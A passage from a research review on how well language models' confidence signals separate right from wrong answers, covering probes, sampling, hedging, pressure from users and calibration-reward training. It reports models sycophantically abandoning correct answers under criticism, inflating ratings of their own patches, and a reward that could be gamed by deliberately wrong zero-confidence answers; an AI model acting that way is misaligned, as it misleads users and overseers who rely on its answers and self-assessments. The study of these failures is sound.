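
$$|P_k - s_k| \;\le\; |P_k - \bar{s}| + |s_k - \bar{s}|$$

The left side is the group's contribution to ECE. The first term on the right is small because confidence stays near the base rate, and the second is small because the signal separates answers poorly. A more informative signal has groups with very different success rates, so its values must spread out too, and their errors can be larger. Agreement among ten samples can only change in steps of 0.1, and it is often close to one extreme. If answers on which all ten samples agree are right 85% of the time, the gap is 0.15, even though a user would learn a great deal from knowing which answers these are.

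The adjustment may even make stated confidence look more informative than it was. It gives higher confidence to question sets that a model finds easy, which produces some resolution in the pooled results without any information about individual questions. Stated confidence correlated only 0.09 with the probe before adjustment. The correlation was 0.83 afterwards, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of that to differences in difficulty between the combinations.

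### Three formats that ranked answers differently

Ghosh and colleagues also had the models express their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of the five labels, and a decision to answer or pass, where a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. If the formats measured the same thing, they should rank the questions similarly. The researchers had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 in advance. The correlations were 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and decisions, and 0.247 between labels and decisions.

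Some of this comes from how coarsely the models used the formats. They gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, which leaves little variation for ranking answers, and a decision to answer or pass has only two values. The models' responses also contradicted each other across formats. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points on average, so it raises the expected score whenever $p$ is above two thirds. A model that is 90% sure should therefore always answer, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90%.

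A user who checks a model's least confident answers would check different ones depending on how the model expresses its confidence. Eyewitnesses' confidence, by contrast, predicted accuracy about equally well whether they expressed it in numbers, set phrases or their own words.

The wording of a self-check matters too, though perhaps less for resolution. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters judge the same answers with the instruction in six languages. AUROC averaged between 0.69 and 0.82 on three question sets, and the language of the instruction changed it by at most 0.02. ECE was poor, at 0.27 to 0.37, and varied by up to 0.04, though relabelling could repair the calibration. The differences can be much larger in single cases. One correct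 French answer had a P(True) of 1.00 with English or French instructions and below 0.001 with Chinese or Hindi ones.

### A probe and a word counter

Ghosh and colleagues trained their probe to predict whether the model's ten sampled answers would vary in meaning more than usual. The training data did not label answers as right or wrong, so the probe separated right answers from wrong ones only to the extent that varied answers tend to be wrong.

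The researchers also trained a simple text classifier on the same task, using only the words of the question and giving more weight to rarer words. For each combination of model and question set, they found the earliest layer at which the probe became informative. The probe at that layer outperformed the text classifier in 2 of 11 combinations on factual questions and 9 of 13 on mathematics.

The probe became informative about 7% of the way through the model's layers for factual questions and 28% of the way for mathematics. Questions about obscure people or books may contain words that reveal their difficulty, so the early signal does not necessarily show that the model has registered whether it can recall a fact. Deeper in the model, the probe's best layer beat the text classifier in all 11 factual combinations, by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUROC, though choosing the best of 21 layers after seeing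 the results favours the probe.

All the models belong to one family, and the largest has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial agents. Only 10 of the 30 combinations of model and question set had all three signals, and each of those had about 100 test questions. The study is good evidence that choosing a signal by ECE can lead to the wrong choice, but weaker evidence that agreement beats stated confidence in general. In models that reason at length, stated confidence mostly does better.

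### More samples from reasoning models

Del and colleagues tested three open-weight reasoning models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, on 17 sets of questions in mathematics, science and the humanities. They sampled up to eight answers to each question, and the models stated a confidence with every answer. The researchers measured stated confidence by averaging the numbers given with the most common answer. They also tested the unweighted average of stated confidence and agreement among the samples.

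| AUROC | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence, 2 samples | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both, 2 samples | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Both, 8 samples | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

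Resolution grew with the number of samples for every signal, but most of the gain came from the first few. Outside mathematics, going from five samples to eight added less than 0.01 to the AUROC of stated confidence. The resolution of agreement grew faster but on average stayed below that of stated confidence. Agreement did better than stated confidence on law questions and on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, but the AIME estimates are imprecise because there were only 60 problems.

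The best use of a second sample was to combine agreement between the samples with stated confidence. In all three subjects, this combination with two samples beat either signal alone with eight. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so agreement alone leaves many questions tied, and stated confidence can rank the questions within each group. In science, two-sample agreement had an AUROC of 0.67, which means that the samples agreed about 33 percentage points more often when the answer was right than when it was wrong. The gain from combining the signals was largest in mathematics, where they were least correlated. The exact weights made little difference as long as both signals were included.

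Long reasoning probably explains part of the disagreement with Ghosh and colleagues. A reasoning model generates and discards several candidate answers before giving a final one, so its stated confidence may already reflect the uncertainty that would make a simpler model's samples differ. Del and colleagues tested one model with long and short reasoning, keeping the total output length the same. Agreement between samples was much less informative with long reasoning, while stated confidence remained a strong signal. The studies also used different questions and formats, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

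More elaborate prompts for a confidence rating helped much less than taking a second sample. The researchers compared six prompts, three for the answering model and three for a separate pass that read its reasoning and rated the answer. In mathematics, just asking for a confidence rating scored 0.73, and telling the separate pass to verify each step scored 0.74. Telling the separate pass to look for hedging language was the worst method in all three subjects.

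### Scales from 0 to 5 and from 0 to 100

Models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 use only a few of the available numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78 to 92% of all its ratings. Gemini gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and it was right on 85% of the questions it rated 95.

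The researchers then changed only the scale in the prompt. They measured resolution with a version of meta-$d'$:

| Meta-$d'$ | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.68 | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.30 | 1.52 | 1.42 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.28 | 1.55 | 1.52 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.39 | 1.62 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
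| Qwen3-30B | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.22 | 0.85 |

Every model did best with a 0–20 scale. Dai and Wang suggest that a coarser scale has too few levels, while a finer one gives a model more chances to fall back on round numbers. The models still favored round numbers when the range was unusual. On a scale from 3 to 38, 58 to 68% of their answers were multiples of five, and up to 21% were clearly outside the range. Even changing 0–100 to 0–97 lowered the scores slightly.

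The clustering on round numbers is clear, but the advantage of the 0–20 scale is less certain. Dai and Wang counted an answer as highly confident if its rating was above a fixed point on the scale, either 90% or 95% of the way up. With the 90% cut-off, a model that keeps writing 95 is highly confident on a 0–100 scale but not on a 60–100 scale, where the cut-off is 96. Their formula for meta-$d'$, $z(\mathrm{HR}_2) - z(\mathrm{FAR}_2)$, depends on the cut-off, so part of the change between scales may come from where the cut-off falls. They also calculated $d'$ from the confidence ratings, which makes their M-ratios hard to interpret, for the reason Cacioli gives. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off and would be a safer basis for choosing a scale, though a 0–20 scale is easy to try in the meantime.

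### Hedging and not hedging

Agents often express doubt in passing, with phrases like "this should work" or "I think the bug is fixed". In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models use such phrases consistently. A model may use "perhaps" at a different level of confidence than a person would, but the word could still be informative if the model always used it at the same level.

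For 13 models and 11 sets of questions, researchers took every sentence that contained a given phrase and measured how often new samples from the same model contradicted it. They averaged the results to give each phrase a level of confidence. Most phrases had similar levels, even though the models' confidence in individual sentences ranged from 0 to 1. The levels also shifted between tasks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a phrase's level predicted confidence in a new sentence with an average error of 0.11 on the same kind of question and 0.22 on a different kind.

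The order of the phrases was more stable, with rank correlations between tasks of about 0.7 or more for most models, but this was partly because the researchers counted the absence of any hedge as a phrase. Without that category, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it did not fall for one small model. For most models, then, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains, and the difference between "probably" and "likely" gives a user little information.

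Liu and Cohan compared the phrases a model uses to express confidence with the agreement among its samples, not with correctness. Their results therefore show how well the phrases track another signal of confidence, so a model that expressed confidence in a mistake would count as rightly confident if all its samples repeated that mistake.

### Spreading probability over several answers

A model that rates only its chosen answer can ignore the alternatives. Tian and colleagues had already improved calibration by asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, but those probabilities did not have to be consistent, and two guesses could add up to 110%. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) asked models to list every possible answer and give them probabilities that sum to 100%. For open questions they added "None of the above", because no list would be complete.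 They used the probability of the top answer as the model's confidence.

| | One number | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice: AUROC | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice: ECE | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1, open questions: AUROC | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1, open questions: ECE | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice: AUROC | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
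| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice: ECE | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B, open questions: AUROC | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B, open questions: ECE | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

In the main comparison, using the full distribution instead of one number reduced ECE by 41 to 67% across the four models. AUROC also rose for every model, but by only 0.01 to 0.11. Much of the benefit is therefore better calibration, which relabelling could also provide. This is expected, because any probability given to an alternative comes from the top answer, whether or not that answer is right. Resolution improves only if the model finds more plausible alternatives when it is wrong.

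Removing either instruction lowered AUROC on open questions. Without "None of the above", Qwen3-4B's AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.60. When the researchers dropped the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 and divided by the total afterwards, GPT-4.1's fell from 0.72 to 0.67, so rescaling did not replace the model's own weighing of the alternatives.

An agent cannot list every patch it might have written, but it could divide its probability among outcomes, such as "all tests pass", "one requirement is missing" and "the change breaks something else". Wang and colleagues tested only questions with definite answers, so their gains may not carry over.

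### Unstated information in forecasting models

If a probe separates right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does, the model has information that is not reflected in that confidence. Sarfati and colleagues looked for such information in models that forecast news events. Unlike Ghosh and colleagues, they trained their probes on whether each forecast turned out to be correct.

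| | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, a model trained specifically to forecast, the probe was better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities but no better at finding wrong forecasts. The improvement in calibration is less impressive than it looks, because the probe was trained on thousands of known outcomes while the stated probabilities were left uncorrected. Forecasts with a stated probability of about 93% were right 70% of the time, so anyone with the same outcomes could have relabelled them as 70%.

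The GLM models had no special training in forecasting, and the probes did find extra information in them. These probes read the model's reasoning, which sometimes already contained its answer or probability, so the researchers removed those cases. The probe's advantage in AUROC was then 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.15, and 0.06 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with an interval that just includes zero. At least one of the three models therefore held information about its errors that was missing from its stated confidence.

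Probes also did well in mathematics. Sarfati and colleagues trained one on 3,999 problems and tested it on harder competition problems. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.75 for token probabilities. After the researchers trained the model to state calibrated confidence, the probe's AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.87 for the next best signal, although relabelled stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe.

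A forecaster's written reasoning can omit information that affects its stated probability. When the researchers removed a single news article from the prompt, Eternis-Forecaster's stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of them (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it does between two ordinary runs. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases.

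### Costs on a long agent task

Nearly all of these comparisons use questions with short answers, for which drawing another sample takes little compute. An agent may work for hours on a task, and the compute each signal requires then matters as much as its AUROC.

| Signal | Requirement | Extra cost for each result | On a long agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number or words | The model's text | A few tokens, or one more reply | Practical at any step |
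| Distribution over answers | The model's text and a list of alternatives | A longer reply | Possible if the outcomes can be listed |
| Token probabilities | Access to probabilities | None | Available, but mostly about routine text |
| P(True) | Access to probabilities | One call that rereads the result | Practical after the work |
| Agreement | The model's text and a way to compare results | A full attempt for each sample | Repeats the whole task |
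| Probe | Access to activations and many graded attempts | Almost none after training | Practical for open-weight models |

Ghosh and colleagues estimate that measuring agreement between samples takes about ten times as much computation as producing a single answer. Del and colleagues recommend stopping at two samples because they allowed up to 60,000 tokens for each. To produce a second sample, an agent has to start again from the original files and redo the whole task, and it cannot safely repeat some actions, such as sending an email.

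Comparing the results is also difficult. Two patches may share no lines and both work, or look alike and contain the same bug. An evaluator could run both on the same inputs and compare what they do, but this would not reveal a misunderstanding that both attempts share. Checking for agreement exposes a failure only when the failed attempts differ from each other. This is a serious limit because Srinivasan and colleagues found that repeated attempts at a software task mostly end the same way.

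A user can instead ask the model to rate one finished patch several times and average the ratings, which takes less compute than repeating the task. This produces finer values and fewer ties, but it measures how stable the model's rating of the patch is and gives no evidence about whether a second attempt would have reached the same result.

Token probabilities need no extra computation, but a long record consists mostly of file names, commands and standard code, which are easy to predict whether or not the fix is right. P(True) avoids this problem because it is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether the result as a whole is correct. It also gives continuous values, where a stated number would often be 90 or 95. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study made a similar check, but they had tools to read the code and stated a number instead of giving a token probability.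 They barely separated good patches from bad ones. Using P(True) would have given their scores a finer scale, but it could not have supplied evidence that their check failed to find.

A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model and can produce an estimate at any step, so the main expense is training it. Sarfati and colleagues trained each GLM probe on 11,835 graded forecasts, and the same number of graded software repairs would cost far more to collect. The probe may also need retraining for a new model or kind of task. For someone who uses a commercial agent through its text alone, a stated number is the only cheap signal on this list that works on any task, and a second attempt is worth paying for mainly when a wrong result would be expensive.

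## Do conversation history, feedback and pressure distort a model's confidence?

Eyewitness research suggests asking for a model's confidence before anyone reacts to its answer, and without signalling which answer is wanted. Experiments on models partly support this. Users who name an answer sway models much more than users who only object, and agents that record their confidence before a complaint keep more of their correct work. But many of the experiments report average confidence or how often a model changes its answer, and neither measures resolution.

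### Advice from another model

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then showed it another model's answer, which was the same, the opposite or masked, along with that model's stated accuracy, from 50 to 100%. The other model was fictional, so they could vary its advice freely. They measured Gemma's confidence by the probabilities it gave the two options.

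With two options, an ideal reasoner who is confident with probability $p$ and hears disagreement from an adviser who is right with probability $q$ should end up with a confidence of

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}$$

Someone who is 80% sure of an answer should drop to 63% when an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, and should change their answer only if their initial confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. Gemma changed its answer much more readily. When it could not see its first answer, it switched more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 96%. Even when the adviser was right only 50% of the time, which made the advice worthless, it switched more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 77%. On average, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have, and supporting advice 1.1 times as much.

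### Objections that name an answer

An objection can include an alternative answer or only express disagreement. Tran (2026, *Not One Belief*) tested the two kinds separately on short factual questions. Naming the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing with the model. Naming a plausible wrong answer made models give up many right answers. Saying "I think that's wrong" without an alternative made answers unstable but corrected few errors. This fits the eyewitness finding that an administrator who knows who the suspect is can influence the witness.

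Tran also followed four confidence signals through the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Signal | Change after the user's follow-up |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Fell as the conversation continued, even when accuracy was steady or rising |
| Probability of the answer's words | Often rose at the same time |
| Probe trained on first answers | Rose for answers that stayed wrong and for answers that became right |
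| P(True) | Barely changed, except when the user talked the model into a wrong answer |

After a single follow-up, expected calibration error (ECE) improved for stated confidence, worsened for word probabilities and stayed about the same for P(True). Whether pressure seems to harm calibration therefore depends on the confidence measure. P(True) also kept its resolution, as it still ranked right answers above wrong ones well after the follow-up. When the user persuaded the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, P(True) fell by about 0.85 on average, which would help to detect the new error.

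*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence from word probabilities and found that persuasive follow-ups raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3.1 8B by 10 to 20 percentage points. But the model's accuracy also fell, because it abandoned right answers far more often than it corrected wrong ones. That drop would have raised an overconfident model's ECE even if its confidence had stayed the same. In 23.7% of the conversations where confidence increased, the model had moved from a right answer to a wrong one. A rise in this measure of confidence is therefore poor evidence that the new answer is better, though the 23.7% figure does not show how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

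### Standing firm as a signal

Whether a model keeps or abandons its answer under pressure is a two-level confidence signal. *CausalT5k* reports how often models abandoned right and wrong answers to 304 questions about cause and effect. The AUROCs below are calculated from those rates with the same formula used for an agent's claims of success.

| | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Accuracy before and after | AUROC of standing firm |
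|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 35% | 88% and 85% | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25% | 0% | 97% and 27% | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 24% | 95% | 82% and 21% | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 0% | 62% and 87% | 0.90 |

*CausalT5k* (2026) correctly describes the fall in Sonnet's accuracy as a failure under pressure. Sonnet still gave up its wrong answers more readily than its right ones, although it had only about ten wrong answers. Haiku, by contrast, gave up most of its right answers and kept nearly all its wrong ones. A user who assumed that a model was right when it stuck to its answer would have been badly misled by Haiku and well served by GPT-3.5.

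These rates depend on how the test applies pressure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that benchmarks for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, each fix the number of turns, the content of the objection and whether it names an answer. Tran's results suggest that naming an answer makes a large difference.

A model should change its answer when it receives good evidence, so a low rate of giving way under pressure doesn't by itself show that the model responds well to challenges. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that Qwen3 gave up right answers under pressure 17% of the time and Llama 3.1 did so 71% of the time. When given genuine evidence, the two models corrected wrong answers at fairly similar rates, 54% for Qwen3 and 61% for Llama 3.1.

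### Recording confidence before a complaint

In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) tested the timing of confidence with five Gemini models, including Gemini 4.0 Argon. In one experiment, an agent judged whether a patch met each of its requirements, received a complaint that named no failing case, and judged again. Its confidence fell about as much on requirements the patch met as on those it didn't. In the strongest models, confidence fell more on the requirements the patch met.

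An equal fall in confidence does little harm to resolution, but the agents acted on their lower confidence and changed their verdict on 12.2% of the requirements that the patch met. Bui then had the agent write down its main claims, the evidence for each and its confidence before it read the complaint. Bui also gave it a rule to keep work it had rated highly in this record unless a check found a fault. With the record and the rule, the agent wrongly changed only one of 6,130 verdicts.

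A second experiment varied when the agent wrote the record. Five models each handled 15 correct drafts that a user wrongly criticised and five flawed drafts that received a valid correction:

| | Correct drafts spoiled, out of 75 | Flawed drafts fixed, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 | 24 |
| Record written after the complaint | 34 | 24 |
| Record written before, without numbers | 32 | 23 |
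| Record written before, with numbers | 9 | 23 |

Recording the same information after the complaint helped little, as the eyewitness research would predict. Using numbers also seems to have helped, but the version without them used a different rule too, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the numbers. The 75 trials involved only 15 different drafts, and the users were simulated. The experiment measured what agents did with their work, so it supports recording confidence first but doesn't show that early ratings have a higher AUROC than late ones.

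Telling models to stand firm worked less well. On questions where half the hints were valid, stronger instructions made the models reject more of the valid hints as well as more of the invalid ones.

### When the answer is the model's own

A model's own answer can influence its confidence even if the user says nothing about it. In the latitude experiment, Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma its first answer in some conversations and replaced it with "xx" in others. Showing the answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 and reduced how often Gemma switched to another answer from 32.5% to 13.1%. When the answer was hidden and Gemma received no advice, its average confidence stayed almost exactly where it should have been.

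In an easy test that asked which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced Gemma's answer with a wrong one. Gemma rejected the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer. It was therefore not simply copying the answer it saw, and could often reject a wrong answer, at least when the error was obvious.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 rate the correctness of patches it had written for SWE-Bench tasks. Its ratings separated correct from incorrect patches less well when the conversation showed that it had written them. The AUROC was 0.99 when the user supplied the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when GPT-5 rated the patch in a later turn of the conversation where it had written it, and 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same reply. Ratings rose most for patches that failed. Confirming feedback similarly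 raises witnesses' confidence most when they are mistaken.

The loss disappeared when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same formats, with an AUROC of 0.99 in both. In a related test of security ratings, telling a model that it had written the code also made little difference. The effect seems to occur only when the model's own work appears in its own part of the conversation, so tests that use other models' patches would not detect it.

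The score of 0.99 is surprisingly high, since Kaddour and colleagues' separate reviewers scored no more than 0.64 on SWE-Bench Pro. The tasks in the older SWE-Bench are easier, and models may have seen some of the published fixes in training. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. A rating in a new conversation is still worth getting, because it takes little compute.

### Longer conversations and corrective feedback

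Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a test of whether people can tell what they saw from what they imagined. They tested six open-weight models from the Gemma and Llama families. A model either received a pair of words or completed a pair itself. It then said whether the second word had come from the user or from its own output, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

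When models handled one pair at a time, they were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. This difference nearly disappeared in longer conversations, where the models worked through a series of pairs before answering questions about them. Without feedback, their average confidence was only 0.06 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. When the researchers told the models after each answer whether it was right, their average confidence was 0.06 points lower on right answers than on wrong ones.

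These differences are tiny on a six-point scale, and the longer task was also much harder. Without feedback, most models had a $d'$ of about 0, so even an ideal observer's confidence would have been uninformative. The lost link between confidence and accuracy therefore mostly shows that the models could no longer do the task. It is weak evidence that long conversations themselves make confidence less informative.

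Llama 3.3 70B is a better test because it could still do the task. With feedback, its $d'$ rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in the shorter of the two series, while the AUROC of its confidence was 0.34, well below chance. But feedback made its confidence more informative for words that had come from the user. The overall AUROC is low because confidence differed between the two sources. Someone who knew which words came from the user could still learn something by comparing the ratings for those words.

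The feedback also differed from the kind that misleads witnesses, because it was accurate and concerned earlier answers. Wells and Bradfield's witnesses heard false praise for the identification they then had to rate.

In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which useful information builds up, so confidence should rise. Estimates from common methods often failed to rise consistently and were poorly calibrated across turns.

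### Questions with a false premise

A question can signal an expected answer before the model answers. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports that four small models stated more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers, with AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36. If this held for ordinary questions, users would do better to trust a model's less confident answers.

However, the two classes came from different kinds of question. Half of the 200 prompts were factual questions with known answers, and the researchers designed the other half to trigger fabrication by asking about things such as nonexistent people, fictional diseases and future events. The AUROC therefore compares confidence across two types of prompt, and does not show whether a model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones on ordinary factual questions. Response length alone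 separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.63, which suggests that the two types of prompt produced different styles of answer.

Correct refusals also make the AUROC harder to interpret. The models handled 75.8% of all prompts correctly, so even if they got every factual question right, they must have handled about half of the unanswerable ones correctly too. If the AUROC sorts responses by type of prompt, a confident and correct "there is no such disease" lowers the model's score.

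The result is still a useful caution about leading questions. Asking what an imaginary study found implies that the study exists, much as a police lineup implies that the culprit is in it unless the witness is told he may not be. Asking the same questions with and without a warning that the study may not exist would show how much of the misplaced confidence comes from the wording.

### "Wait" and "hmm"

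Some phrases in a model's reasoning are associated with higher confidence but not with higher accuracy. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for such phrases in seven models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave its chosen option after reasoning. Combinations of "option" with "wait" or "hmm" predicted higher confidence, although a person would probably read them as signs of doubt. Phrases about checking for mistakes predicted lower confidence.

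To test whether the phrases caused the confidence, the researchers told seven models to avoid them and, in a separate test, to use them. Telling models to avoid the phrases lowered ECE in six of the seven and raised AUROC in six. For Qwen2.5, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.78, but accuracy also rose, from 27% to 50%, so the instruction changed much more than the model's wording. Telling models to use the phrases also lowered ECE in five of the seven, which is hard to explain if the phrases cause overconfidence.

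ECE is a poor guide here, as Phi-4 mini's results show. When the model had to use the phrases, its accuracy fell from 66% to 25%, about chance with four options. Yet its ECE improved from 0.29 to 0.13, while its AUROC stayed at 0.51.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Distorted confidence does more damage if the model uses it to decide what to do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions, then repeated them with a fifth option to abstain. The model's confidence the first time was a much better predictor of whether it would abstain than the question's difficulty or topic. It abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77%, and more often when its confidence was lower.

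The researchers then found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's internal activity that distinguished high-confidence cases from low-confidence ones, and pushed the activity each way along it while the model answered. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that confidence has a causal effect on abstention. However, the direction may partly represent the tendency to abstain itself, because the researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining.

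Models can make poor use of their confidence when choosing which questions to answer. GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer them all, and on 69.1% of the 434 it chose to answer. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. If that AUROC held here, and confidence followed equally wide bell curves for right and wrong answers, GPT-4o would have been right on about 94% of the 434 questions it was most confident about. A user with access to the probabilities would do better to set a cut-off than to let the model choose.

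Stated confidence also predicted abstention, even after accounting for the probabilities, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. When pressure shifts a model's stated confidence, its behavior may therefore change too, as with Bui's agents.

### Restarting the witness

The analogy with eyewitnesses is strongest where someone suggests an answer or where confidence rises most on errors. It also applies to written records. Bui found that an agent sometimes copied a mistaken complaint into a later record as established fact, much as Jennifer Thompson came to remember a hesitant identification as a confident one.

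Witnesses react more strongly to being told they were right than to being told they were wrong, whereas Gemma overreacted to disagreement and responded almost correctly to agreement. When a model is under pressure, preventing unjustified doubt may therefore matter as much as preventing unjustified confidence.

The largest difference is that a model, unlike a witness, can be questioned again without any memory of the feedback. A user who forgot to ask for the model's confidence before complaining can return to a copy of the conversation from before the complaint and ask there, as long as the same model is still available. For an agent, this also requires restoring the files to their earlier state. To measure the distortion, the user can put a neutral question to one copy and a leading question to another. Kumaran and colleagues likewise measured Gemma's first confidence without leaving any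 trace of it in the second prompt.

Starting a new chat removes the influence of the conversation but doesn't change what the model knows. Tran took 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice and asked them again in a new chat, and the model got none of them right. When Tran let the model abstain, it did so on 94% of these persistent errors but also on 62% of the answers that had stayed right, giving an AUROC of 0.66. A new chat can also discard useful evidence, such as the test results an agent saw while it worked. It is therefore often best to ask a copy of the model that has the evidence from the work but has not yet seen the user's reaction.

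## Can training teach a model to recognise its own failures?

Developers can train a model to rate its confidence more accurately by rewarding ratings that match its results. This usually improves calibration and often improves resolution. But a model can gain resolution just by recognising hard tasks. In an experiment that checked for this, an agent learned to recognise sooner which tasks it would fail, but showed little sign of learning to tell failing attempts from successful ones at the same task.

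### What a calibration reward teaches

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. To train confidence, a developer can use the reward

$$r = 1 - (c - y)^2$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is 1 minus the squared error that the Brier score averages. If the probability of success is $p$, the average reward is

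$$p\,[1-(1-c)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-c^2] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c = p$. A model with a 70% chance of success therefore scores 0.79 on average if it reports 70% confidence, and 0.75 if it reports 90%.

Here $p$ is the chance of success given the information the model has about the task. If the model can't distinguish between its tasks, its best strategy is to claim the base rate every time, and that already earns much of the reward. Suppose an agent completes 40% of its tasks and always claims 80%, for an average reward of 0.60. Lowering every claim to 40% raises the reward to 0.76. If the agent also separated tasks with a 70% chance of success from tasks with a 10% chance, as agent B did at the start, it would earn 0.85. Learning the base rate therefore adds 0.16, and separating the tasks adds another 0.09. The base rate is also easier to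 learn, because it requires the same change on every task.

The imbalance is greater when success is rare. An agent that succeeds on 5% of its tasks and always predicts a 5% chance of success scores about 0.95, so even perfect predictions could add only about 0.05.

### Rewarding right answers and calibrated confidence

A model trained only on this reward could earn the maximum by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for a right answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. Its reward is

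$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

A model that states its true chance of success earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. Some proper scoring rules lack this property. If a logarithmic score replaced the squared error, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0.

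The incentive to attempt hard tasks is still weak. A model that attempts a task with a 10% chance of success, and reports 10% confidence, receives an average reward of 0.01, barely more than if it failed on purpose. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a paper on training agents that use tools, points out that a right answer given with 0% confidence is rewarded no more than a wrong one given with 0% confidence. It proposes an alternative reward that gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0.

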